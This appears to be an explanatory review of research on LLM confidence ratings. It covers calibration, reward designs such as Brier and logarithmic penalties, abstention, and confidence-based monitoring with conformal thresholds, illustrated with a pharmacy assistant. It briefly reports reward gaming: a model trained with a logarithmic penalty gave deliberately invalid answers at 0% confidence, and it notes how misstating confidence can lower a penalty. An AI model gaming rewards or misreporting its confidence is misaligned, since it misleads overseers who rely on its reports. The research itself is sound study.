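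Weakening the biased components during the rating step cut the Llama model's ECE from 0.570 to 0.020 on one set of questions. Platt scaling, a standard method that relabels the ratings without changing the model's internals, reached 0.008 and did better than the intervention in all four reported comparisons. The intervention setting with the lowest ECE had a worse Brier score than a milder one (0.161 against 0.146), which suggests that the stronger correction erased some useful differences between ratings. Zhao and colleagues did not measure AUROC. A uniform bias doesn't change the order of the ratings, so removing it won't necessarily make failures easier to find.

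### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can act on the rating itself. When developers train a model to reason, they usually give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model loses nothing by sounding certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score. Their model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence $q$. With $c=1$ for a right answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

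$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 100%, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. If it states 70%, it earns 0.91 when right and −0.49 when wrong, for an average of 0.49. If it states 50%, the average is 0.45. In general, for an answer with probability $p$ of being right,

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

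The last term is zero only when $q=p$, so the model always does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The remaining term, $p^2$, rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Not every scoring rule has this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, honest confidence still maximizes the average reward for a given answer, but that reward is $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. The model could then get a higher reward, exactly 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a guessing game with five options. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty almost always gave an invalid answer, while the one trained with the Brier penalty guessed correctly 34% of the time. On a realistic set of questions, the logarithmic version did not fail this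 way and was only slightly worse than the Brier version.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on either maths or HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The table compares the new reward with the usual one.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, usual reward | AUROC, new reward | ECE, usual reward | ECE, new reward |
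|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Maths | Three maths sets | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Maths | Five other sets | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Accuracy on the training domains barely changed. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, since prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Some of the improvement carried over to other kinds of question, but ECE there was still high, at above 0.20. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, such a reward encourages calibration but does not guarantee it, so calibration has to be checked on new data.

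The HotpotQA result doesn't test recall alone. The researchers supplied eight paragraphs with each question and often removed the relevant ones, so the model could lower its confidence by noticing that evidence was missing. The averages for the other sets also combine recall and reasoning. *CALIBER* provides a clearer comparison. After training on maths alone, post-answer AUROC was higher on trivia than on maths.

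For maths, Damani and colleagues also estimated how much evidence of correctness the finished solutions contained. They trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to judge the ordinary model's solutions, and it reached an AUROC of 0.78. The stated confidence of a model trained with the new reward matched that figure when the model was first trained on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis, so most of the original shortfall seems to have been avoidable.

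However, this version's accuracy outside maths fell to 43.8%, against 50.9% without the practice examples, partly because it put stray numbers in the space for the answer. Adding a line to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

### Separating the answer from the rating

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that the combined reward could also reduce accuracy on hard reasoning tasks. They argue that changes that make an overconfident model more accurate also tend to make it more confident, while better calibration requires it to be less confident. Their method therefore rewards the reasoning and answer tokens separately from the confidence rating tokens. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths and on programming. The table gives accuracy, then AUROC.

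| Test | Usual reward | Combined reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.0%, 0.475 | 90.2%, 0.782 | 90.2%, 0.861 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0%, 0.556 | 32.8%, 0.823 | 41.6%, 0.914 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 32.0%, 0.693 | 26.7%, 0.785 | 31.4%, 0.796 |

Ratings that had barely predicted failure on maths became good predictors of it, without a loss of accuracy. This is the strongest evidence against a fixed limit on how well self-reports can predict reasoning failures. The AIME test again has few distinct problems, but MATH-500 is larger and shows a similar gain.

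Under this method, a model can sometimes reduce its penalty by misstating its confidence. The penalty is the absolute difference between the model's rating and a target that combines its success rate over eight attempts at the question with the outcome of the attempt being rated. Suppose the two parts have equal weight and the model succeeds 70% of the time but can't tell which attempts are right. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one, so the average penalty is 0.21 if the model states 70% but 0.15 if it states 85%. In practice, calibration was still slightly better than with the combined reward, with an average ECE of 0.128 against 0.139 over five maths tests.

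Using the success rate as a target also teaches the model how hard each question is for it. Some of the improvement in AUROC may therefore come from better estimates of difficulty rather than from spotting errors in particular solutions.

### A failed experiment on recall and its partial rescue

Training can also fail if the examples are badly chosen. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tried to improve Gemma 3 4B's confidence ratings on trivia, with the method and the criteria for success registered in advance. The model answered each of 2,000 questions ten times. Cacioli converted the number of correct answers to each question into a confidence between 5% and 95%, then trained the model to give its most common answer together with that confidence.

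To avoid teaching the model false answers, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was correct. Nearly all of these had a target confidence near 95%, so the model had almost no examples of when to be unsure. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered rules, this result counted as a failure and meant the project should stop.

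Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, a change not in the registered plan. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, higher than the 0.701 Cacioli obtained from the model's token probabilities. When Cacioli shuffled the confidence targets among the questions as a control, AUROC was 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets and not from practising the format.

The fix was only partial. Accuracy still fell to 49.7%, and the model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 77% of the answers it rated 95% and 22% of those it rated 5%. On MMLU, which was not part of the training, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. The result also comes from one training run of a single small model.

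Before any training, a probe on the same model had reached an AUROC of 0.837, so the activations already contained much of the information in the trained ratings. Cacioli instead describes the training as compressing the number of correct answers out of ten, a signal with an AUROC of 0.999. That figure isn't a fair benchmark, because counting correct answers requires the answer key.

The ten attempts also provide evidence on whether recall is all-or-nothing, which the earlier calculation of a limit on pre-answer reports had to assume. The model was right every time on 48% of the questions and wrong every time on 36%. It was right on some attempts and wrong on others for only 15%, at least for this model on trivia.

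### Information the model does not have

Better self-reports can't reveal an error that leaves no trace in a model's internal signals. Orgad and colleagues asked four models each trivia question 30 times and trained probes to recognise different patterns of failure. The probes easily identified questions that produced many different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90), but were much worse at identifying questions on which a model kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). The internal signals behind a consistently wrong answer seem to be much like those behind a correct one, so rewarding honest confidence could do little except lower the ratings of similar answers in general.

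On reasoning tasks, a model can often compute the information it is missing. The question contains everything needed to find the error, so a model can produce new evidence by checking its answer before rating it, and training can encourage this. On a long proof, however, checking may take as much computation as solving the problem again.

If a model has stored the wrong birth year for an obscure botanist, more thinking won't help unless it recalls a related fact that conflicts with the date. Otherwise, the correction has to come from an outside source.

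## How monitoring of a deployed model should use task type

A company that uses a closed model usually can't retrain it or probe its activations, but it can still make use of the difference between recall and reasoning. Suppose a pharmacy's assistant gets questions such as "What is the maximum daily dose of this drug?" (recall) and "How many tablets does a patient need for a 12-day course that halves the dose every three days?" (reasoning). A monitor could handle each question in four steps:

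1. Classify the question as recall, reasoning or a mixture, using a small model or simply the part of the application it came from.
2. Choose the signal that best separates right from wrong answers on that type, such as an ability rating for recall or an effort rating for reasoning.
3. Compare the signal with a threshold based on graded answers to questions of the same type.
4. Show the answer if it passes. If it fails, check it again, and pass it to a person if doubt remains.

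Since studies disagree about which type has the more predictable failures, the company should choose its signals by testing its own model.

### What the type of task adds

Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured how much it helps to choose the rating by type of task. Averaged over 17 categories from their five schemes, AUROC was 0.710 with the best rating for each category, compared with 0.682 for effort alone and 0.664 for confidence alone.

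Choosing the rating by task category, instead of always using effort, helped mostly on factual questions. Effort was already the best rating in 12 of the 17 categories. Switching from effort to ability raised AUROC by 0.173 on factual knowledge and by 0.171 in the "evaluate" category, which includes AA-Omniscience. These two categories account for nearly three quarters of the total gain, so a monitor that can only tell factual questions from everything else would get most of the benefit.

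The gain also depends on the model. With tasks sorted by type of knowledge, choosing the best rating for each category improved on confidence by 0.153 for one Qwen model but only 0.008 for GPT-5.2 mini. These figures are somewhat too high because the researchers picked the best rating using the same answers they scored it on.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend using the model's self-reported effort to predict failures when the task type is unknown, and the best rating for that type when it is known. If there are enough graded answers, they recommend a learned combination of all the ratings, which helps most on reasoning tasks.

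The company also has to decide whether to ask for the rating before or after the model answers. *Beyond Calibration* points out that a post-answer report requires only one more short prompt if the application has to produce an answer anyway. A pre-answer report is worth considering when it could let the application skip the model's answer, for instance by sending a question straight to a stronger model.

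### Letting the model decide when to abstain

A simpler design would let the model decline questions it expects to get wrong. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this on their hard tasks with six models. In one version, they only told the model that it could abstain. In the others, they first had the model rate its confidence, the effort it expected to need, its ability, or all three.

Two models benefited considerably from giving all three ratings first. DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy was 38.2% when it had to answer every question and 53.4% on the questions it chose to answer after giving the ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 41.5%. Only mentioning the option to abstain produced smaller gains, to 44.4% for DeepSeek and 32.2% for Claude.

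Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B rarely abstained, although their ratings helped predict which answers were correct. To score the ratings, the study ranked the questions by rating and averaged the model's accuracy over every possible cutoff, from keeping only the best-rated questions to keeping them all. Ratings unrelated to correctness would score about the same as the model's overall accuracy, which was 0.52 for Gemini and 0.27 for Llama. Gemini's effort ratings scored 0.72, and the average of Llama's three ratings scored 0.50. But after rating its effort, Gemini declined to answer only 0.2% of the AA-Omniscience questions. When it had to answer, it got 43% of all the questions wrong.

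A company using Gemini would therefore do better to collect the ratings and apply its own threshold. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the researchers ranked questions from all the hard tasks together, so some of the ratings' value may come from differences in difficulty between tasks.

The models also handled recall and maths differently. The table shows results on AA-Omniscience and on the maths questions from Humanity's Last Exam when models rated their expected effort before answering. The accuracy figures compare accuracy on all questions with accuracy on only those the model did not decline.

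| Model | Recall, declined | Recall, accuracy | Maths, declined | Maths, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 54% | 22.3% → 44.4% | 27% | 13.2% → 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61% | 21.7% → 50.3% | 67% | 4.1% → 3.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58% | 21.8% → 40.2% | 35% | 11.8% → 15.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 57.0% → 57.1% | 7% | 21.4% → 22.5% |
| Qwen3 30B (reasoning) | 36% | 14.2% → 19.4% | 1% | 2.4% → 2.4% |
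| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 19.6% → 20.8% | 2% | 3.8% → 3.9% |

On recall, abstention roughly doubled the accuracy of the first three models. GPT-5.2 mini declined more than half of the questions but, on these figures, still answered about nine in ten of those it could get right. On maths, Claude declined two thirds of the questions and was no more accurate on the rest. The maths results are imprecise because the questions were so hard that there were few right answers. Still, a company that relied on these models to abstain would get much more protection on recall than on maths.

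### How AUROC affects the amount of checking

A lower AUROC means that staff have to check more right answers to find the same number of wrong ones. To estimate how many, suppose each answer has a suspicion score, such as its effort rating, and that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions with the same spread. If the average wrong answer scores $d$ standard deviations higher than the average right one, then

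$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$.

To catch 90% of failures, the threshold must be 1.28 standard deviations below the average score of the wrong answers. The monitor then flags a fraction $\Phi(1.28 - d)$ of the right answers by mistake. An AUROC of 0.88 corresponds to $d = 1.66$, so this fraction is $\Phi(-0.38)$, or about 35%.

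The table applies this to 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong. The first three AUROCs are the averages that Bhattacharyya and colleagues found for the best single rating on retrieval, analogical reasoning and mathematical reasoning. The last column shows how many errors staff would find if they had time to check only the 200 most suspicious answers.

| Type of task | AUROC | Right answers flagged | Answers to check to catch 270 errors | Errors found in 200 checks |
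|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.88 | 35% | 516 | 160 |
| Analogical reasoning | 0.76 | 61% | 698 | 123 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.63 | 79% | 824 | 89 |
| Any, with a useless rating | 0.50 | 90% | 900 | 60 |

If the pharmacy wants to catch nearly every error, the maths rating barely helps. Staff would still have to check 824 answers instead of 900, and it would be simpler to check them all. But if they can check only 200 answers, they will find about 50% more errors by using the rating to choose which ones than by choosing at random. Whether a weak rating is worth using therefore depends on how many errors the company can accept missing.

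Real ratings are coarser than a normal distribution. Many answers share the same rating on a ten-point scale, so moving the threshold by one point can add hundreds of answers to check. Pooling easy and hard tasks also inflates the figure for retrieval. It is about 0.77 when each task is scored separately, which would require nearly as much checking as the second row.

### When stated confidence never changes

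Some models give confidence ratings that are not useful at any threshold. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (August 2026) audited the model with roughly 3 billion parameters that Apple lets app developers run on its devices. The model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% on factual questions and had an AUROC of 0.471, slightly worse than chance. Three other small models had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52.

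People reading the answers would have had little else to help them spot the errors. A classifier trained on 15 features visible to users, including an answer's length, readability and hedging, separated the model's confident right answers from its confident wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.548.

They then compared signals on trivia and on the GSM8K word problems, this time letting the model answer freely instead of in a fixed format. These are the AUROCs:

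| Signal | Trivia | Word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Hedging compared with checking in the written reasoning | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Response length | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Response length did not help predict failures on trivia but was moderately informative on word problems. Pandey and colleagues suggest that length reflects difficulty only when the model works through a problem. The hedging measure added nothing once they accounted for length.

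Repeated sampling was the best signal on both types of question, but it takes five times as much computation, which drains a phone's battery and slows the response. Compared with response length, which takes no extra computation, sampling raised AUROC by 0.236 on trivia and by 0.109 on word problems. An app that needs to limit computation could therefore sample repeatedly on factual questions and, on reasoning questions, only when the first response is unusually long.

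Pandey and colleagues also used sampling to make the model abstain whenever its five answers disagreed too much. On 103 factual questions, accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, but it answered only 28.2% of the full set. Right answers fell from 44 to 24, and wrong answers from 59 to 5. A pharmacy would probably accept fewer right answers in exchange for so few wrong ones, but the makers of a quiz app might not.

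The abstention rule worked even better on questions with a false premise, such as those about something that does not exist. It cut confident inventions from 75% to 2.6% of the 76 questions. This test can't measure how many good answers the rule would have blocked, because the right response to every question was to decline or correct the premise.

The second check should also suit the type of question. For recall, looking up the fact in a trusted source is better than repeated sampling, which misses false answers that the model repeats every time. For reasoning, a program can often recompute the result or test the code. These checks matter especially for AI agents, since some become more overconfident as they work.

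### A threshold for each type

A single threshold that is right on average can still be wrong for every type of question. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals. These errors can cancel out, so the model looks well calibrated overall. Group-wise calibration avoids this by comparing confidence with accuracy separately for each type of question.

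With enough graded answers, a company can also get a statistical guarantee, using a method from a field called conformal prediction. It chooses the highest error rate it will accept among the answers it shows, $\alpha$, and the risk it will take that the guarantee fails, $\delta$. For each possible threshold, it counts the $n$ graded answers that would pass and the $k$ of those that are wrong. It then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of $p$ that solves

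$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

If the true error rate were higher than the bound, a sample with so few errors would have a probability below $\delta$. The company uses the loosest threshold whose bound is at most $\alpha$.

With $\alpha$ = 10% and $\delta$ = 5%, a threshold passes if at least 29 graded answers clear it and none of them is wrong. With one wrong answer it needs 46, and with five it needs 103. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the company should either correct for the number of attempts or test the thresholds in an order fixed in advance and stop at the first one that fails.

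The guarantee is that, with at least 95% probability, no more than 10% of the answers shown will be wrong. It applies to the answers as a whole, so any particular answer may still be wrong. It holds only if new questions come from the same source as the graded ones.

Some methods offer a weaker guarantee. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) explains that one earlier method limits the model's wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those it declines to answer. If that limit is 5% and the model answers only a fifth of the questions, a quarter of its answers could be wrong. The error rate among the answers given is more useful because users see only those answers.

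An overall guarantee can still fail for a particular type of question, or for the questions as a whole if the mix changes. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small models on multiple-choice questions. When the mix of groups differed moderately from the calibration data, the error rate under a single threshold for all groups exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

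Their alternative sets a separate threshold for each group in a hierarchy, such as hard questions within one subject. If a group's threshold rejects an answer, or the group has too few graded answers to set one, the method applies the threshold of the larger group that contains it. The method keeps the total risk at $\delta$ by dividing $\delta$ equally among the groups. With five groups and a total risk of 5%, each group gets 1%, which raises the smallest sample that can pass from 29 to 44 error-free answers. The researchers required at least 30 graded questions per group, but a group often needs more.

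For two of the three models, this method never exceeded the limit in 500 trials on ARC, a set of school science questions. However, the share of questions the models answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On a harder set, one of these two models abstained from every question and the other still slightly exceeded the limit.

When Salem and colleagues removed difficulty from the hierarchy, the method exceeded the limit in about 11% of the ARC trials, as often as a single threshold did. Sorting questions into recall and reasoning may therefore not be enough. The pharmacy might also need separate thresholds for common and rare drugs, which fits the view that ratings largely reflect how hard a question looks.

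No method can reach a strict limit without declining some questions. Suppose a model gets a share $\mu$ of its answers wrong. A perfect monitor would withhold only wrong answers, and even it would have to withhold a share $a$ large enough that $(\mu-a)/(1-a) \le \alpha$. Rearranging this gives the minimum that *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) attributes to Kotte:

$$a \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

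If 30% of a model's answers are wrong and the limit is 10% of the answers released, the monitor must withhold at least 22% of answers. In the audit of Apple's model, the error rate fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, which requires withholding at least 48%. The model withheld 72% because it also withheld correct answers when its samples disagreed.

### Misclassified and mixed questions

The procedure depends on a classifier that will make mistakes. The three strong models that sorted tasks for Bhattacharyya and colleagues agreed only moderately, even with a full description of each task. A single question from a user may be harder to classify.

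Choosing between confidence and effort by task type can improve a monitor even if it misclassifies a fair number of questions. Suppose a fifth of questions are factual and the rest procedural, and the monitor uses confidence for questions it classifies as factual and effort for the others. In the 38-task study, confidence had an AUROC 0.142 higher than effort on factual questions and 0.088 lower on procedural ones. If the monitor misclassifies the same share of each type, that share would have to exceed about 29% before it did worse on average than a monitor that used only effort. This is a rough estimate, since AUROCs for different groups don't simply average.

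Classification mistakes also need not invalidate the thresholds. If the company sorts its graded answers with the same classifier it uses in operation, each threshold reflects the questions that end up in that group, including the misplaced ones. The error limit is then guaranteed for questions the classifier labels as recall, rather than for true recall questions. Misplaced questions still make the ratings less informative within a group, so the monitor has to withhold more answers.

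A question that needs both recall and reasoning could belong to both groups. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* allows such overlaps and aims for confidence that is accurate in every group a question belongs to. A simpler rule is to show an answer only if it passes both thresholds, but this flags more right answers for checking. If the recall threshold flags 35% of right answers and the reasoning threshold flags 61%, and their mistakes are independent, together they could flag about 75%. Where possible, it would be better to split the question, for example by looking up a drug's dose in a database and having the model do only the arithmetic.

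### When the questions or the model change

Even when a question's task type is labeled correctly, the threshold can be wrong if new questions differ from the graded ones used to set it. In Kale's tests in Marathi, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence before answering had a calibration error of 0.122 on translated trivia but 0.378 on questions about local events. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 0.205 and 0.421.

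A classifier would label both the translated and the local questions as factual recall in Marathi, so a threshold set on the translated questions would look safe and then fail on the local ones. Grading new answers would reveal the problem but not solve it, because the pre-answer ratings barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones on the local questions (an AUROC of 0.521 for GPT-5.4 and 0.558 for Claude). By the earlier calculation, a monitor that caught 90% of failures at an AUROC of 0.521 would also flag about 89% of right answers. Such questions should go to a person or a local source, whatever the model's rating.

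A new version of the model can have a similar effect. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, 2026, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers but more wrong ones too, and its net score is slightly lower. A company that relied on Mythos 5's abstentions to limit wrong answers would therefore get more of them after the upgrade, even if its users asked the same questions. The comparison covers only recall, so the company would have to test reasoning questions separately.

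Regular spot checks can catch both kinds of change if staff sample from the answers the monitor has let through. Suppose the promised error rate is 10%, and each month staff grade 100 such answers of one type and raise an alarm at 16 or more errors. If the true rate is still 10%, the chance of a false alarm is about 4% each month. If it has risen to 20%, the chance of catching the change in the first month is about 87%. After an alarm, staff can set a new threshold from recent answers, as Salem and colleagues did to restore their guarantees after changing the prompt's wording.
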